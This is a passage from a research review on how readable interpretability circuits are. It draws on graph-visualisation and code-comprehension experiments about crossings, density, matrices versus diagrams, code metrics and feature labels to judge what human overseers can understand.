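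Some of these reversals are unsurprising, because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% gets the answer wrong, although its probabilities are almost right. A circuit that gives them 80% and 20% has much less accurate probabilities but still gets the answer right.

Testing a circuit can also change how it behaves. To isolate the circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model, so the circuit receives inputs it would not normally get. Geng and colleagues picked 100 persistent reversals, in which the faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit, and restored some of the model's normal signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them. In a separate test, they altered known circuits while keeping the number of edges the same. The circuits were for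 a task in which any year later than the starting one is a correct answer. The score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were all zeros. In the reversals with zeros, the favoured circuit answered correctly about 26 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit, even though both were the same size.

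## Evidence from reading network diagrams and program code

Researchers who study circuits have mostly measured the circuits and seldom tested the people who read them. Researchers in two older fields, visualisation and software engineering, have tested people on similar material for decades. Visualisation researchers have timed people tracing paths through diagrams of nodes and edges, the form in which most readers see a circuit. Software engineering researchers have studied how programmers work out what unfamiliar code does. Both groups have also checked whether simple counts, such as the number of edges or lines of code, predict how well people perform on these tasks.

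### The same graph drawn in different ways

A diagram can become much harder to read without gaining any nodes or edges. Purchase, in *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, drew one graph of 16 nodes and 28 edges in ten ways and tested the drawings on 55 computer science students. For each drawing, the students had to find the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. They also had to work out how few nodes, and how few edges, someone could remove to cut two nodes off from each other. The drawings came in pairs that differed mainly in one property, with one version that Purchase expected to be easier and one that she expected to be harder:

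| Property | Time, easier version | Time, harder version | Errors in three questions, easier version | Errors in three questions, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge crossings | 66 seconds | 140 seconds | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Bends in the edges | 67 seconds | 81 seconds | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Symmetry | 56 seconds | 68 seconds | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Angles between edges | 77 seconds | 68 seconds | 0.36 | 0.38 |
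| Alignment to a grid | 71 seconds | 77 seconds | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Crossings more than doubled the time and raised the share of wrong answers from about 10% to 27%. Bends significantly affected only errors, and symmetry only time. The other two properties made no significant difference. Crossings would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary diagrams, because Purchase compared a drawing with no crossings to one with many.

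Crossings also help explain why extra edges make a diagram so much harder to read. A graph with 28 edges has 378 pairs of edges that might cross, and one with 56 edges has 1,540. Tests of whether people understand sparse circuits better therefore need to control the layout, because a tidy drawing could make sparsity look more helpful than it is.

### How many nodes and edges people can follow

Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, varied the size of the graph instead. They showed 22 people with a background in computer science 42 graphs with between 25 and 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. The participants had to count the nodes on the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, or say they were unsure. They could not move or highlight anything.

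| Edges per node | Smallest graph on which most answers were wrong or unsure | Edges in that graph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

These limits are rough because the sizes went up in steps of 25 nodes, but they show that the number of nodes and the number of edges each matter. People got at least half the answers right on graphs with 50 nodes and 200 edges, but not on graphs with 50 nodes and 300 edges or with 100 nodes and 200 edges. On graphs with 75 or more nodes and six edges per node, they did about as well as random guessing.

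The researchers combined accuracy, time and rated difficulty into a single measure of how hard each graph was. The number of nodes, the number of edges and the number of crossings each explained about 70% of the variation in this measure. The number of nodes and a measure of crossings together explained 84%. Because all three counts rise together as graphs grow, Purchase's experiment is better evidence that crossings themselves matter.

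The length of the shortest path was a poor predictor by itself, although an earlier experiment by Ware and others had found it was one of the best. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think this is because the earlier graphs were easy, with only 42 nodes, few crossings and 93% correct answers. People find the path quickly in a small, clear diagram, so its length determines most of the work, but in a cluttered one they have to check many other paths first. The number of steps in a well-pruned circuit may therefore matter more than its total size, as it did for decision trees.

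The time people spent on the hardest graphs was a misleading measure of difficulty. Across all graphs, the number of nodes had a correlation of 0.71 with rated difficulty and 0.55 with errors, but only 0.22 with time. On the densest graphs, its correlation with time was about zero, probably because people soon saw that the task was too hard and chose "unsure". Pupil dilation and most of the brain measurements also rose with difficulty and then fell, which suggests that people had stopped trying. Quick approval of a large circuit therefore doesn't show that an overseer found it easy, because they may have given up.

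Many pruned attribution graphs far exceed these limits, but the nine-edge circuit for closing quotation marks is well within them. These experiments did not test the slower task of working out what the nodes mean.

### Diagrams and tables

Whether a graph is too large also depends on what the reader wants to know and how the graph is displayed. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared diagrams with matrices. A matrix has a row and a column for every node, and a filled cell marks an edge between the row's node and the column's node. The graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes, and the densest had 3,600 edges.

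*Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014) lists the seven tasks. People estimated the number of nodes and edges, found the most connected node, and looked for a named node, an edge, a shared neighbour and a path. With more than 20 nodes, matrices worked better for most of these tasks, but diagrams were always better for finding a path. No lines cross in a matrix, so a reader can check a connection by looking at one cell, but following a path requires finding a new row at every step.

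An overseer might therefore do better with a table when checking whether one feature directly affects another, but might need a diagram to see how the prompt led to the answer. Switching formats does not change the number of nodes or edges.

Interactive displays may help with larger graphs. In *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov tested 864 people online with two real networks, one of 258 cooking ingredients and one of 332 airports. Participants could zoom in and point at a node to highlight its connections. On ten tasks about connections, people with diagrams were more accurate than people with matrices on five and less accurate on three. Matrices were better on two of four tasks about groups of nodes. The study had no static version, so it can't show how much the interaction helped.

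### Whether code metrics predict understanding

Software engineers have many more measures to choose from, but these predict understanding poorly. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 metrics, including the number of loops, the length of lines, the quality of the documentation and the reader's experience. They asked 63 students and professional developers to read up to eight Java methods each, from a set of 50, which produced 444 readings in all. A method is a named block of code that does one job, and these were about 30 to 70 lines long. After each reading, people said whether they understood the method, and those who said yes answered three questions about it.

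Many of the metrics were near-duplicates, so the researchers reduced them to 73. Of these, 51 had no correlation of even 0.1 with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were these:

| Outcome | Metric with the strongest correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Time until people said they understood | How unevenly conditions were spread over the lines | 0.11 |
| Whether people said they understood | Length of the longest line | −0.13 |
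| Whether people said they understood | Experience with Java | 0.13 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | How closely the wording in different parts of the code was related | −0.16 |

The last result is the opposite of what the researchers expected, since more closely related wording went with fewer correct answers.

The study probably understates the effect of length, because it excluded very short and very long methods. Differences between readers also obscured differences between methods, since correctness varied slightly more among people reading the same method than among methods read by the same person. A metric computed only from the code can't predict the variation that comes from the reader.

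People were often wrong about whether they had understood. They said they understood in about 69% of readings, but in about three in ten of those (about 20% of all readings) they then got at least two of the three questions wrong. No metric helped much in predicting which claims were mistaken. An overseer's claim that a circuit makes sense should be tested with similar questions.

One newer metric does better, at least for time. The company SonarSource designed Cognitive Complexity to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds a point for each loop or condition, and more if that loop or condition is inside another. Two separate conditions score 1 + 1 = 2, but if one is inside the other, they score 1 + 2 = 3. The metric therefore partly reflects how the parts depend on one another, as well as how many there are.

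Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, combined ten studies with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. Not every study measured every outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
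| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity related to concentration | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer with more complex code and found it harder, but they made only slightly more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spent more time on difficult code to make sure their answers were right. The alien experiments had a similar result, and their participants were also free to take their time. Longer code tends to contain more loops and conditions, so length may explain some of the link between complexity and time.

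The correlation of 0.54 is not directly comparable with those that Scalabrino and colleagues found, because they used a different kind of correlation. A value of 0.16 on their scale corresponds to about 0.25 on the scale in this table. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also averaged the results for each piece of code over all its readers, which cancels out many of the differences between people. Their result is better evidence of how long a typical reader will take than of whether a particular overseer will understand.

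Metrics may also predict only some kinds of understanding. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of Java exams in which several metrics were related to how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but none was significantly related to how well they explained in words what the code did. Similarly, someone might be able to follow a circuit's steps on one prompt without being able to say what the circuit is for.

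Even positive results can be hard to repeat. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* reused the code from an earlier experiment that had linked some metrics to understanding, but its results did not support the earlier findings. Its participants were bachelor's students, whereas the original participants were master's students in another country.

Models seem to be better at predicting which of two pieces of code people will find easier to understand than at scoring each piece separately. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained models for both tasks and compared each with simple baselines, such as always choosing the most common answer. Models that scored single pieces beat their baselines by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse than the baselines. Models that compared two pieces beat theirs by an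 average of 137.8% when predicting all readers' combined judgement, and 74.7% when predicting one person's.

These percentages come from different baselines, so they don't mean that comparisons were four times as accurate. Nearly all the data were students' ratings of how readable the code was, which may not match how well they understood it. Still, a designer often only needs to know which of two versions is clearer, such as a circuit before or after its features are grouped. Researchers could ask people to compare the two versions, then test whether people make better predictions with the preferred one.

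### What names contribute

People rely on names to read both code and circuits. Scalabrino and colleagues found that people were slightly less likely to say they understood code when its names were longer on average (correlation of −0.12) or contained words with many possible meanings (also −0.12). These correlations are weak and concern only whether people thought they understood. The researchers did not show people the same code with different names, so other differences between the pieces of code could explain the correlations.

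A clear name can also leave out information the reader needs. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of a call to a function named "getCookie". The name is easy to read, but a programmer who hasn't used the function won't know whether it can return nothing, cause an error or change something else in the program. Similarly, if a feature is labelled "dangerous dose", the reader may still not know whether it fires on all dangerous doses or only on those of some drugs.

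The risk is greater with features because nobody chose their purpose, so a person or language model has to infer each label from examples and may get it wrong. Programmers name code whose purpose they know, and usually expect other people to read it. A patient reader can also work out what badly named code does by following its instructions. A circuit's weights show how strongly one feature affects another, but not what either represents, so a reader who doubts a label has to go back to the text or images that activate the feature.

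### Which findings carry over to circuits

The effects of crossings and density on path-finding probably carry over to attribution graphs, because they depend on following lines rather than on what the nodes mean, but the exact limits may not. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on graphs, found that researchers rarely test directly how large a diagram can get before people can't use it. Abdelaal et al., in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based*, warn against judging size and density without considering the type of network, and report that 68% of studies used graphs whose edges have no direction. Attribution graphs have directed edges arranged in layers, which could make them easier to follow.

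Reading a circuit also differs somewhat from finding the shortest path, because a circuit's edges have different strengths. If the influence along a path is the product of its edge weights, a path of two edges weighted 0.1 each has an influence of 0.01, while a longer path of three edges weighted 0.9 each has an influence of 0.73. Someone who picks the shorter path as the more influential one has misunderstood the circuit, even though they read the diagram correctly. Purchase likewise distinguishes reading a graph's structure from using the graph for a real task, and warns that the results could differ.

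The instructions in a program fully determine what it does, so someone who follows them correctly will get the right answer. A pruned attribution graph leaves out part of the model's computation, and readers can't recover that part by studying the graph longer, so extra time may improve their accuracy less than it would with code.

Researchers could adapt Cognitive Complexity to circuits by counting the places where one feature's effect depends on another, rather than all the features, and adding more points when these dependencies build on one another. The code studies suggest that this count would predict reading time better than it would predict mistakes, but researchers would have to test it with people to learn whether it works better than counting nodes.

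The effect of labels needs a direct test too. Researchers could show three groups the same circuit and ask them to predict the model's output on new prompts. One group would see accurate labels, another would see numbers in place of labels, and the third would see labels that include one plausible but wrong one. If the group with the wrong label did worse than the group with numbers, designers would have good reason to leave a feature unlabelled when they are unsure what it represents.
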